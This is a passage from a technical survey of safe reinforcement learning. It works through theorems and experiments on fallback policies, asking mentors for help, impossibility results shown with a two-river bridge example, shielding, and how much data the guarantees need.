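$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information that the agent could collect about the dynamics in that time. The proof splits the shortfall of each episode into two parts. The agent may have planned badly because its model was wrong, or it may have used the fallback policy where the best policy would have been safe. Both parts shrink as the model improves. ActSafe's theorem has no counterpart to this bound, because an agent that ignores reward for a whole stage can have any amount of regret.

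For the average shortfall to approach zero, $\Gamma$ must grow more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. This holds for very smooth dynamics, where $\Gamma$ grows like a power of $\log N$, but not necessarily for rougher ones. Even if $\Gamma$ were only $\ln N$, the bound on the average shortfall, ignoring constants, would not fall below 1 until about two billion episodes. The theorem therefore shows that the agent improves in the long run, but it is of little use for the few hundred episodes that a real robot can complete.

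### SOOPER in simulation

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, a race car, and a point-shaped robot that has to find its goal among fragile vases. They trained the fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physics. The race car's simulator, for instance, ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same fallback policies. SAILR also switches to a safe policy when necessary, while CRPO and a Lagrangian method, both common for constrained problems, don't guarantee safety during training. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the budget on the same task. Each cost measurement was an average over 128 runs, so SOOPER stayed within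 the budget in expectation, but not necessarily in every run.

SOOPER also stayed within its budget when the agent had to balance a pole using only small grey-scale images, and when its fallback policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator. In another test, random disturbances changed each control input by up to 0.25 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The proof assumes a different kind of noise, but the agent remained safe and performed about as well as before.

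Two further tests show why the fallback policy and the early end of simulated runs matter.

- Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in one task, which made it harder to find. An agent that used the old policy only as a fallback, and learned its own policy from scratch, failed to solve the task within 200 episodes. An agent that also *started* from the old policy succeeded. With simple braking as the fallback, an agent that started from the old policy was safe but learned more slowly.
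- When simulated runs didn't end at the switch, the agent never learned to avoid it. On two tasks it kept incurring high costs and relying on the fallback policy.

### SOOPER on a real car

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car receives 60 commands per second, and its controls and the cameras that track it both have a delay. The fallback policy came from a simulator.

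After training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy. Its average cost over five repetitions stayed within the budget throughout. In a second version, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while staying within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds very little to it. These trials therefore show that the car avoided serious collisions on average, but it may still have touched tyres.

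None of these agents meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Like MOReL, they measure uncertainty by how much neural networks disagree, not with Gaussian processes. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their tests, but nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the resulting error bars. The agents also had to learn the reward and cost from experience. The main proof assumes both are known, although Wendl and colleagues outline how to extend it.

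## Ask an adviser where mistakes cannot be undone

A fallback policy lets an agent retreat, but the agent can't use it to judge whether an untried action is worth the risk. In the river example, someone who knows the bridge could tell the agent what to do.

Suppose the agent thinks that $p$ is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. With one reliable answer from the adviser, it crosses if $p$ is 0.5 and stays if $p$ is 0.1, so it has no shortfall in either case. Its expected value is then 3.25, compared with 2.7 for always crossing and 2 for always staying.

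The adviser's answer doesn't make the bridge any stronger, so if $p$ is 0.5, a well-advised agent that maximises reward still falls half the time. An adviser who wants to prevent every fall must advise against crossing unless the bridge is certain to hold.

An agent that works for years faces many such decisions, and people don't have time to answer a question at every step. The theory therefore has to specify what the adviser must be able to do and when the agent should ask.

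### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can hand over any single step to an adviser, who then acts in its place. The agent sees what the adviser did and what happened next. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value the agent can still achieve.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some number $\epsilon$.

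These conditions concern expected reward, so they don't rule out falls. If $p$ is 0.5, crossing earns an average of 0.5 per step in the long run, compared with 0.2 for staying, so the adviser may cross. If $p$ is 0.1, it must always stay.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it for a while. It takes an action itself only if the adviser would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis, which means the action doesn't lead into a trap under any of them. Otherwise it asks the adviser to act. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, so that a very unlikely danger can't make it ask forever.

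Suppose the adviser in the bridge example crosses one time in ten if $p$ is 0.5 and never if $p$ is 0.1. When the agent wants to cross, it has to ask, because the adviser would never cross if $p$ were 0.1. If the adviser crosses, the agent knows that $p$ is 0.5. Each time the adviser stays, the odds that $p$ is 0.5 fall by a tenth. With $\eta = 0.05$, the agent gives up on the bridge after the adviser has stayed 28 times, and never asks again. If $p$ is in fact 0.5, the chance that the adviser stays 28 times in a row is about 5%.

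The agent asks only when its remaining hypotheses differ on what the adviser might do, so seeing the adviser's action gives it information on average. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts out lacking $\ln N$ units of information, and each request supplies at least about $\eta\epsilon$ units on average. The expected number of requests is therefore at most about $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$, which is 139 for the bridge.

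Kosoy proves that, with suitable settings, the agent's shortfall from the true optimum, as a share of the maximum value, is at most of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The number of requests over its lifetime is of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent looks 16 times as far ahead, the bound on its relative shortfall halves and the number of requests doubles. Always asking would not achieve this bound on the shortfall, because when every action is safe, an adviser who picks actions at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always lets that adviser act never improves.

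The constants are large. For the two bridge hypotheses, the bound on the shortfall drops below a tenth of the maximum only if $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about six million, ignoring a constant factor. With ten hypotheses, that threshold is about 50,000 times larger. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designer has to choose the settings in advance for a particular discount factor.

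### An adviser to match or surpass

Cohen and Hutter (2020) require much less of the adviser, whom they call a mentor, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The mentor can follow any policy on the agent's list of possible policies. The true environment must be on the agent's list of possible environments, but both lists can be infinite, and what happens next may depend on the whole history.

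The agent keeps the most probable environments, just enough to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%, and plans for the worst of them. A purely pessimistic agent would hardly explore, so at each step this one also draws an environment and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs. The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor would earn more in that environment than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

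Cohen and Hutter multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so staying on the bank is worth 0.2 and crossing is worth 0.45 or 0.09. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent takes both cases seriously and stays. It might ask only if it draws both the good bridge and a mentor who crosses. If each has a probability of one half and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks on about one step in 32. (The theorems require every real reward to be above zero, so the pit would have to pay a little.)

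Cohen and Hutter's agent learns less from a refusal than Kosoy's agent does, because it keeps separate beliefs about the mentor and the environment. If the mentor stays instead of crossing the bridge, Kosoy's agent becomes more convinced that the bridge is dangerous, while Cohen and Hutter's agent concludes only that this mentor tends to stay.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor goes to zero. They also prove a safety theorem: for any event in a chosen class that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The designer doesn't need to know how to describe the event, so the theorem can cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. But once the mentor has caused an accident, the theorem no longer covers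 accidents of that kind.

None of these results establishes how quickly the agent learns or how many requests it makes by a given time. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties.

### Advice about similar situations

A robot that rarely meets the same situation twice has to apply advice from one situation to others like it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is possible.

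In their model, each situation $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each action $a$ has a probability $\mu(s,a)$ of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The product of these probabilities over $T$ steps is the agent's chance of survival. The agent never observes the probabilities. It can only ask the mentor, who always gives the same answer $\pi^m(s)$ in the same situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

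$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

An agent that uses the advice for $s'$ in situation $s$ therefore loses at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. Suppose bridges up to 20 years old never fail, each further year adds 2 percentage points to the risk, and the mentor crosses only bridges that never fail. Here $L$ is 0.02 per year, so an agent that applies advice about a 20-year-old bridge to one that is half a year older takes a 1% risk.

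This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for advice goes to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor never would. They divide the range of situations into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. For example, suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks for advice 1,000 times, with 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

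The mentor's rule must therefore also be simple enough to learn. In the theorems, the measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$ of the set of rules the agent considers possible. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for every combination of answers. For rules of the form "cross if the bridge is younger than some age", $d$ is 1. The agent must know this set, and the situations must not be too concentrated in a few places, though a stricter measure of simplicity makes the second condition unnecessary. The difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival then goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor.

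### Why mistakes cost little and requests become rare

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) generalises this argument and extends it to agents that also have to earn reward. The paper's agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a test of familiarity.

The learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and it learns from about $k$ requests that the agent makes at random in $T$ steps. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier situation, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, where it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the predicted action. If it finds one, it follows the prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action.

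The proof first shows that the algorithm makes at most about $T/k$ wrong predictions, up to a factor that depends on $d$, $\log T$ and how concentrated the situations are. This bound holds because the mentor's rule belongs to a simple set.

It then limits the damage from each one. The agent follows a wrong prediction only if the mentor chose the same action within a distance $\varepsilon$, so by local generalisation the mistake costs at most $L\varepsilon$. With $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the total damage is at most about

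$$\underbrace{T^{1/(2n+2)}}_{\text{mistakes}} \times \underbrace{L\,T^{-1/(n+1)}}_{\text{cost of each}} = L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

Requests become rare because only so many unfamiliar situations fit into a limited space. Among the situations where the agent asked although its prediction was correct, any two in which the mentor chose the same action are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the later one would have been familiar. If the situations lie on a line of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, there can be at most 100 of them for each action. In $n$ dimensions, this maximum grows like $1/\varepsilon^n$. The limit on wrong predictions covers the requests the agent makes when its prediction is wrong.

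For one dimension and $L = 1$, the two settings give the following figures, without the extra factor:

| | 10,000 steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Random requests | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Requests in unfamiliar situations, per action | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes | 10 | 100 |
| Total damage | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but they do less total damage because it is stricter about what counts as familiar. However, even for $d = 1$, the extra factor is at least about 14 in the last column, which raises the limit on total damage from 0.01 to 0.14.

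This version needs fewer requests than the one in the 2024 paper but allows more damage. In one dimension, the number of requests grows like $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{5/6}$, and the total damage shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn very little reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that never restarts could also earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, even with infinitely many states. Earlier results of this kind, including Kosoy's, assume finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

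They compare two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the agent falls into the pit while the mentor crosses safely, the comparison therefore counts the reward the agent loses at every later step. They then split the difference in reward into the part due to the agent choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the part due to the agent having ended up in worse states.

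The number of mistakes limits the loss from worse actions, since each mistake reduces the immediate reward by at most 1. To limit the loss from worse states, the proof reuses the bound on total damage. That bound holds for every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalisation, because the agent never observes $\mu$ and so its behaviour can't depend on it. This means $\mu$ can stand for the probability that the next state lies in any given set. The probability that the agent is in that set at a given time therefore differs from the mentor's by at most the total damage. In the example with 100 million steps, this difference is at most 0.01 without the extra factor. The agent then loses at most 0.01 of reward per step by being in worse states, or a million in total, and about 100 in total through worse actions.

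This also limits the risk of traps. An agent that falls into the pit stays there until the end, so its chance of falling in exceeds the mentor's by at most the same 0.01.

In $n$ dimensions, both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This is slower than $T$, but only just if $n$ is large:

| Numbers that describe a state | Share of steps with a request, in a run of a million steps | Length of run for a share of 10% |
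|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 4 | 25% | 10 billion steps |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ steps |

The figures leave out constants. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it takes too much computation. They suggest that a set of earlier records could greatly reduce the number of requests, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

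The extension to reward also needs a much stronger form of local generalisation, which applies to the probabilities of the next states. Wherever the mentor's advice changes between two similar situations, both actions must lead to nearly the same states. Crossing a bridge and staying on the bank lead to different states, so if the mentor crosses bridges up to 20 years old and refuses older ones, the assumption fails for bridges just above and below that age, however gradually the risk increases. It holds only if there is a clear gap between the bridges the mentor accepts and those it refuses.

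### When the adviser is wrong, slow or no better informed

An agent that is compared with its adviser inherits the adviser's errors. Its shortfall from the optimum is

$$V^* - V^{\text{agent}} = \big(V^* - V^{\text{adviser}}\big) + \big(V^{\text{adviser}} - V^{\text{agent}}\big),$$

and the theorems by Plaut and colleagues limit only the second part. If $p$ is 0.5 and an overcautious mentor always stays, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and still fall short by 2.5. Cohen and Hutter's agent may do better than its mentor, but nothing guarantees that it will.

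Kosoy's guarantee reaches the true optimum, but only if the adviser sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. Even a rare mistake by the adviser can mislead the agent. If the adviser crosses a dangerous bridge by mistake and happens to get across safely, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which a sound adviser would have refused to cross, and treats the bridge as safe from then on.

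Plaut and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that anyone using AI where the stakes are high should make sure that a mentor who is almost always safe is available. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better not to use AI for that task. This rule is reasonable for surgery or driving, where experienced people exist, but it would exclude tasks that nobody yet knows how to do safely.

An adviser who knows no more than the agent can't help with the bridge. Kosoy's conditions rule out such an adviser, since to meet them the adviser would have to stay when $p$ is 0.1 and sometimes cross when $p$ is 0.5, without knowing which value is correct. Kosoy argues that the knowledge needed for any task a person can do already exists. It is difficult to pass on because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, but an adviser can demonstrate it without explaining it.

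Cohen and Hutter give a related reason for having the mentor act rather than approve the agent's plans. People may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but they are unlikely to carry out such a sequence by accident.

A bigger gap in the theory is that the adviser in all these models responds within the same step. The race car in the previous section received 60 commands per second, far too many for a person to advise on individually. A fallback policy could hold the system steady while the agent waits, but only where it is safe to wait. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available and would like to find methods that work without one.

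The agent must also recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major open problem. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or why two situations are alike. But if a rotten bridge looks just like a sound one to the agent's sensors, the agent will treat it as familiar and cross without asking, even if the mentor would have noticed the rot.

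### No experiments with these algorithms

The four theoretical papers report no experiments, so their predictions about how often an agent would ask are untested. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested a related idea on simulated control tasks. The agent learns to detect and avoid states it can't leave on its own, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If it enters one, it asks a person to step in.

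This kind of help comes after the mistake. In the river example, a person brings a ladder when the agent calls from the pit. People don't have to watch the agent constantly, but the help only works if someone can still undo the damage.

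## What has to be known in advance, and which optimum is promised

Every safe learner described so far receives some help before it starts, such as a practice bridge, a baseline policy or an adviser. Designers have to supply this help and may get it wrong, so they would prefer to do without it. We can use the river example to prove that they can't, because it is small. The same proof shows why most safe learners are guaranteed less than the optimal value.

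### Two rivers that look the same from the bank

Suppose the pit is a trap and the agent stands at one of two rivers without knowing which. At the first river the bridge always holds ($p = 1$), so the best policy is to cross at once, which is worth 9. At the second it always fails ($p = 0$), so the best policy is to stay, which is worth 2.

Until the agent crosses, all it observes at either river is a reward of 0.2 per step. Under any rule, even a random one, its probability of crossing at a given step is therefore the same at both rivers. Let $T$ be the step at which it crosses, counting from zero, and let $q = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ be the expected discount factor at that time. Then $q = 1$ if the agent crosses at once and $q = 0$ if it never crosses.

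Before crossing, the agent collects $2(1-\gamma^T)$. Crossing then adds $9\gamma^T$ at the first river and nothing at the second. On average its value is $2 + 7q$ at the first river and $2 - 2q$ at the second, so the shortfalls are

$$7(1-q) \quad\text{at the first river and}\quad 2q \quad\text{at the second.}$$

A larger $q$ lowers the loss at one river and raises it at the other. The two losses are equal at $q = 7/9$, where both are $14/9$, or about 1.56. Every learner therefore loses at least $14/9$ at one of the two rivers.

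A longer horizon doesn't reduce this minimum loss, which is 15.6% of the maximum value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and approaches 16% as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But if the pit has a ladder, an agent that crosses once to find out loses at most 0.4 in total at any discount factor, which is negligible over a long life.

The loss is much larger if the agent also has to be safe. Suppose it must avoid the pit with probability at least $1-d$ at the second river. Every crossing there ends in the pit, so the probability $q$ that the agent crosses is at most $d$, and this holds at the first river too. The shortfall at the first river is therefore at least $7(1-d)$. With $d = 0.01$, the agent loses at least 6.93 out of 9, no matter how long it waits or how well it computes.

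None of this contradicts the PAC guarantee for R-max, which counts no further loss once the agent is in the pit.

Knowing the odds helps only a little, because the agent can choose which mistake to risk but still does not know which river it is at. If both rivers are equally likely, the average shortfall is 1 for crossing and 3.5 for staying, so an agent that maximises expected reward crosses and falls half the time.

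### Places the agent can never reach

Unreachable states cause a milder problem. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a simulated taxi. The designer lists all 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them can never occur. An optimistic learner assumes that these states are highly rewarding and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

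Their algorithm, TUCRL, temporarily gives up on such states. At step $t$, it rules out a move from a state-action pair to a state it has never visited if it has tried that pair more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times. With ten states and two actions, this threshold is 10 tries at step 2,000 and 100 tries at step 200,000. Because the threshold rises, the agent occasionally reconsiders moves it had ruled out.

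For rewards between 0 and 1, TUCRL's regret after $T$ steps is at most about

$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma S_C A T} + D_C^2 S^3 A,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. $S_C$ is the number of states the agent can reach, $D_C$ is the diameter among those states, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action there. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which states are reachable. In the taxi test, the regret of an earlier optimistic algorithm, UCRL, grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task.

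The theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. It therefore covers places the agent can't enter but not places it can't leave, such as the pit.

Fruit and colleagues also prove that unreachable states have a price. In their example, the agent can earn 0.5 per step where it is, or it can try to reach a second state that pays 1 per step. Each attempt earns nothing and succeeds with probability $\epsilon$, rather like pushing a door that may be stuck or may be locked for good. They prove that no learner can do both of the following, even if it knows everything except $\epsilon$:

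- For every $\epsilon$ above zero, bring its average loss below one sixth per step within a time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.
- If $\epsilon$ is zero, keep its regret down to a power of $\log T$.

Over a million steps, for example, a regret of $\ln T \approx 14$ allows 28 pushes. A door that opens once in a thousand pushes would have a 97% chance of still being shut after that many. A regret of $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$ allows 2,000 pushes, which have about an 86% chance of opening the door.

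Prior knowledge prevents this slowdown. If the agent knows that $\epsilon$ is either zero or at least 0.01, it can give up after a few hundred pushes. The minimum transition probability $\tau$ in Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) serves the same purpose. Without such knowledge, unreachable states slow learning, but the average shortfall still goes to zero, unlike in the two-rivers example.

### Agents that try everything

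*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) extends this kind of argument to a much more general setting than the river and door examples. The agent never restarts, and what happens next may depend on its whole history. It can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class, the gap between the optimal value from its current position and the value it achieves goes to zero with probability 1. The definition sets no deadline and doesn't count early losses. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and earns nothing from then on, meets this definition.

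The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that earns nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets infinitely many recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' word, "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself.

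The proof again uses two environments that look the same to the agent. Suppose that in the first, the agent keeps getting the chance to try something but tries it only five times. The second environment is identical until the sixth try, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both, so it never makes the sixth try in either. In the second environment it therefore misses the maximum reward, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do. So if an asymptotically optimal agent keeps getting the chance to try something, it must try it infinitely often. If each try carries at least a fixed risk of destroying the agent, its destruction is certain.

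At the river where the bridge always fails, such an agent is certain to end up in the pit, because it can't rule out that the bridge will hold from tomorrow on and so eventually crosses.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. This theorem is stronger because asymptotic optimality requires much less than low regret. But it doesn't limit how soon the accident happens, and "incapacitated" overstates the alternative. The formal definition also counts destruction as inaccessible if opportunities for it continue but the risk they carry shrinks towards zero, so an agent that becomes steadily better protected satisfies the theorem without losing anything it needs.

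An agent can avoid this by giving up on asymptotic optimality. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it on the first step is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875 (on a scale where 1 is the maximum). If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance of ever getting a reward from it at 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent may then wrongly avoid the second action forever, and whether this is acceptable depends on how good its initial beliefs were.

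Cohen and colleagues' agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, leaves exploration to a mentor. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, it did better than both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

### What each approach has to be given

The two-river proof relies on three conditions. The agent observes the same things at both rivers until it crosses, a fall is permanent, and a safe agent is almost never allowed to risk a fall. Each approach changes at least one of these conditions.

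| Approach | What the designer supplies | What changes at the two rivers | What the guarantee compares the agent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic exploration | A way back from every state, such as a reset | A fall costs little | The optimal value |
| Enlarging a safe set | A safe starting set and a measure of similarity | Practice elsewhere reveals which river it is | The best policy that can always return safely |
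| Cost budget | A baseline with slack, and a fresh start for each episode | The agent may cross now and then | The best policy within the budget |
| Calibrated model with a fallback | A limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and a safe set or policy to start from | Data from similar situations reveal which river it is | The best safe policy the agent can work its way towards |
| Adviser | Someone who knows the danger | The advice reveals which river it is | The adviser's value, or the optimal value if the adviser sometimes acts optimally |
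| Shielding | A model of everything that affects safety | The designer already knows which river it is | The best policy the shield allows |

Designers can sometimes replace one requirement with another. Prajapat and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning policies safely needed resets, and that their own earlier method without resets needed exactly known dynamics. SageDynX needs neither, but it does need a safe set to start from. The researchers suggest building this set around a resting point, such as a drone's hover, by sampling plausible models and finding one measure of distance from that point that shrinks under every sampled model.

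Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. An engineer can test a reset button, and an agent can measure how well a baseline policy performs by following it. But nobody can confirm that two bridges are alike without testing both. It is also hard to confirm a limit on how irregular the dynamics are, because they could always change abruptly between two measured states.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* states its prior knowledge as a probability distribution over possible environments. Moldovan and Abbeel allow correlations between places in this distribution, so a rover, for example, might expect similar slopes to be similarly hard to climb. Their method needs these correlations to explore safely. Researchers usually treat the uncertainty about each state-action pair as independent because this makes planning easier, but then the agent learns nothing about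 one place from experience in another, and can learn about a danger only by meeting it.

### Shielding

Shielding requires the most knowledge in advance. The designer supplies a model of the part of the environment that matters for safety. Before learning begins, a program called the shield uses this model to work out which actions to forbid. It then checks every action the agent chooses and replaces any forbidden one with a safe one.

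To find the forbidden actions, the program first removes every state that is a violation. It then removes every state in which each available action might lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield forbids any action that might lead to a removed state. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall and its speed, in cells per step, can drop by only one each step. After a step at a speed of three, it will travel another $2 + 1 = 3$ cells even if it brakes at once. The shield therefore forbids such a step if it would leave fewer than three free cells.

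The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. A warehouse robot's shield needs the floor plan and the braking distance, while the robot can learn from experience which shelves are worth visiting. Strict safety also doesn't require exact probabilities, only a list of what can happen. If that list is complete, the agent stays safe throughout learning, with no statistical error.

At the two rivers, however, the designer has to decide whether to put a fall on the list. If it is included, the agent loses 7 at the river with the sound bridge, and if it is left out, the agent falls at the other river. Roderick and colleagues make a similar point about earlier methods that learn unknown dynamics safely but assume enough prior knowledge to determine what is safe before exploring.

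A person can also act as the shield by blocking dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than their own mentor-based agent if the person can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes so little with what the agent does. They doubt that people can recognise danger reliably in many complex environments.

### Why the target is lower than the optimal value

A learner that must be safe at both rivers loses at least $7(1-d)$ at the first, so no theorem can guarantee it the optimal value at both. Most guarantees for safe learning therefore cover only the safe optimum, which can be far below the optimal value.

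The difference is largest when a valuable action carries a small risk. If the bridge holds with probability 0.99, crossing is worth 8.91. An agent that knows this but must limit its chance of ever falling can do no better than the following:

| Allowed chance of falling | Best value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1% | 2.69 |
| 0.5% | 5.46 |
| 1% | 8.91 |

Here, ruling out the last 1% of risk reduces the value by more than three quarters. If staying on the bank earned no reward, the value would fall to zero. A theorem that guarantees the safe optimum does not limit this loss.

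Moldovan and Abbeel object to demanding certainty because, on most real systems, some very unlikely sequence of events could break the machine. A helicopter that had to be certain of landing safely could never take off. Their safety level allows some risk, which permits a higher target.

The safe optimum can also be low when there is no risk at all. In the earlier example of a sound bridge that the agent can cross in only one direction, it is 2 instead of 9, because Roderick and colleagues count only places from which the agent can return. Without this rule, the guarantee could fail even when crossing leaves the agent better off. Suppose the one-way bridge leads to a small island where the reward is 0.3 per step, and a second sound bridge leads from there to a place where the reward is 1. If the island offers nothing to practise on, the agent never learns that the second bridge is safe, so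 it stays on the island and gets a value of 3, compared with 2 on the original bank. But the best safe policy from the island is worth 9, so the agent falls short of the safe optimum by 6 on every step, forever, whereas on the bank its shortfall was zero.

Other safe places are impossible to reach safely, so the guarantee by Prajapat and colleagues leaves out the car's full-speed jump over a ditch. The two-river argument shows that no safe learner could guarantee this jump without further knowledge. Suppose the car can't clear a second ditch at any speed. If all safe trials look the same at both ditches, a car that stays safe at the second can't jump the first.

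An agent with a lower target still needs prior knowledge. If the agent can walk back over the sound bridge, the safe optimum at the first river is 9, and the proof applies to it unchanged. ASE can guarantee this value only because its designer supplies analogies. SafeMDP is guaranteed only to certify what its starting set and its assumptions about similarity allow, so the guarantee doesn't cover the bridge if nothing within reach resembles it.

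### Weaker assumptions that might be enough

The proof shows that safe learners need some prior knowledge, but it doesn't establish the minimum they need. The answer would change if someone proved that one of the following assumptions is sufficient.

ASE needs suitable analogies for every safe action it might have to certify. It might be enough for the designer to supply analogies for a single near-optimal policy and its return path. ASE would have to change to work with this smaller set, because it currently discards an action permanently if it finds no analogous safe action to practise on, even though one might become available once the safe set has grown.

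Designers also have to supply numbers, such as the smallest possible transition probability or a limit on how irregular the dynamics can be. A weaker assumption would be that the dynamics are no more irregular outside the safe set than inside it. The agent could then estimate the limit using data from inside the safe set, so the designer would not have to guess it. The agent would still have to assume, without checking, that the dynamics outside resemble those inside in this way.

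For environments without traps, Fruit and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee extends to an agent that starts in a state it can't return to. In the main class of environments they study, the agent can earn the same long-run average reward from every state, so leaving one for good does no lasting harm. If the guarantee does extend to this case, the agent would no longer need to be able to return, only to lose nothing in the long run by leaving. That would cover a robot that leaves its factory for good, but not one that falls into the pit.

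No such result could make one piece of advice enough for every danger. If the agent faces a hundred unrelated bridges, the two-river proof applies to each separately, so the agent needs outside information about every bridge it is to cross safely.

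## Whether the guarantees hold in practice

A theorem's guarantee may not hold for a real machine, even if the designer has supplied everything the theorem requires. The theorem may need more data than the machine can collect, and some of the designer's numbers may be wrong guesses.

### How much data the theorems need

Solving the standard bound on the $L_1$ error, which interval estimation uses, for the number of tries gives

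$$n = \frac{2\big[\ln(2^S-2)+\ln(1/\delta)\big]}{e^2}.$$

For ten possible next states, an error of $e = 0.002$ and 95% confidence, this is $2 \times (6.93 + 3.00)/0.000004$, or about 5 million tries of a single state-action pair.

That figure is for checking one pair once, but a proof needs every error bar to be right after every update. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) shows that interval estimation handles this by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/(2SAm)$, where $m$ is the maximum number of tries per pair. With ten states and two actions, the requirement rises to about 15 million tries per pair, or 300 million in total. At 60 steps per second, the rate at which Wendl and colleagues' race car receives commands, this would take 58 days without a break, even if the agent could go straight to whichever pair it needed.

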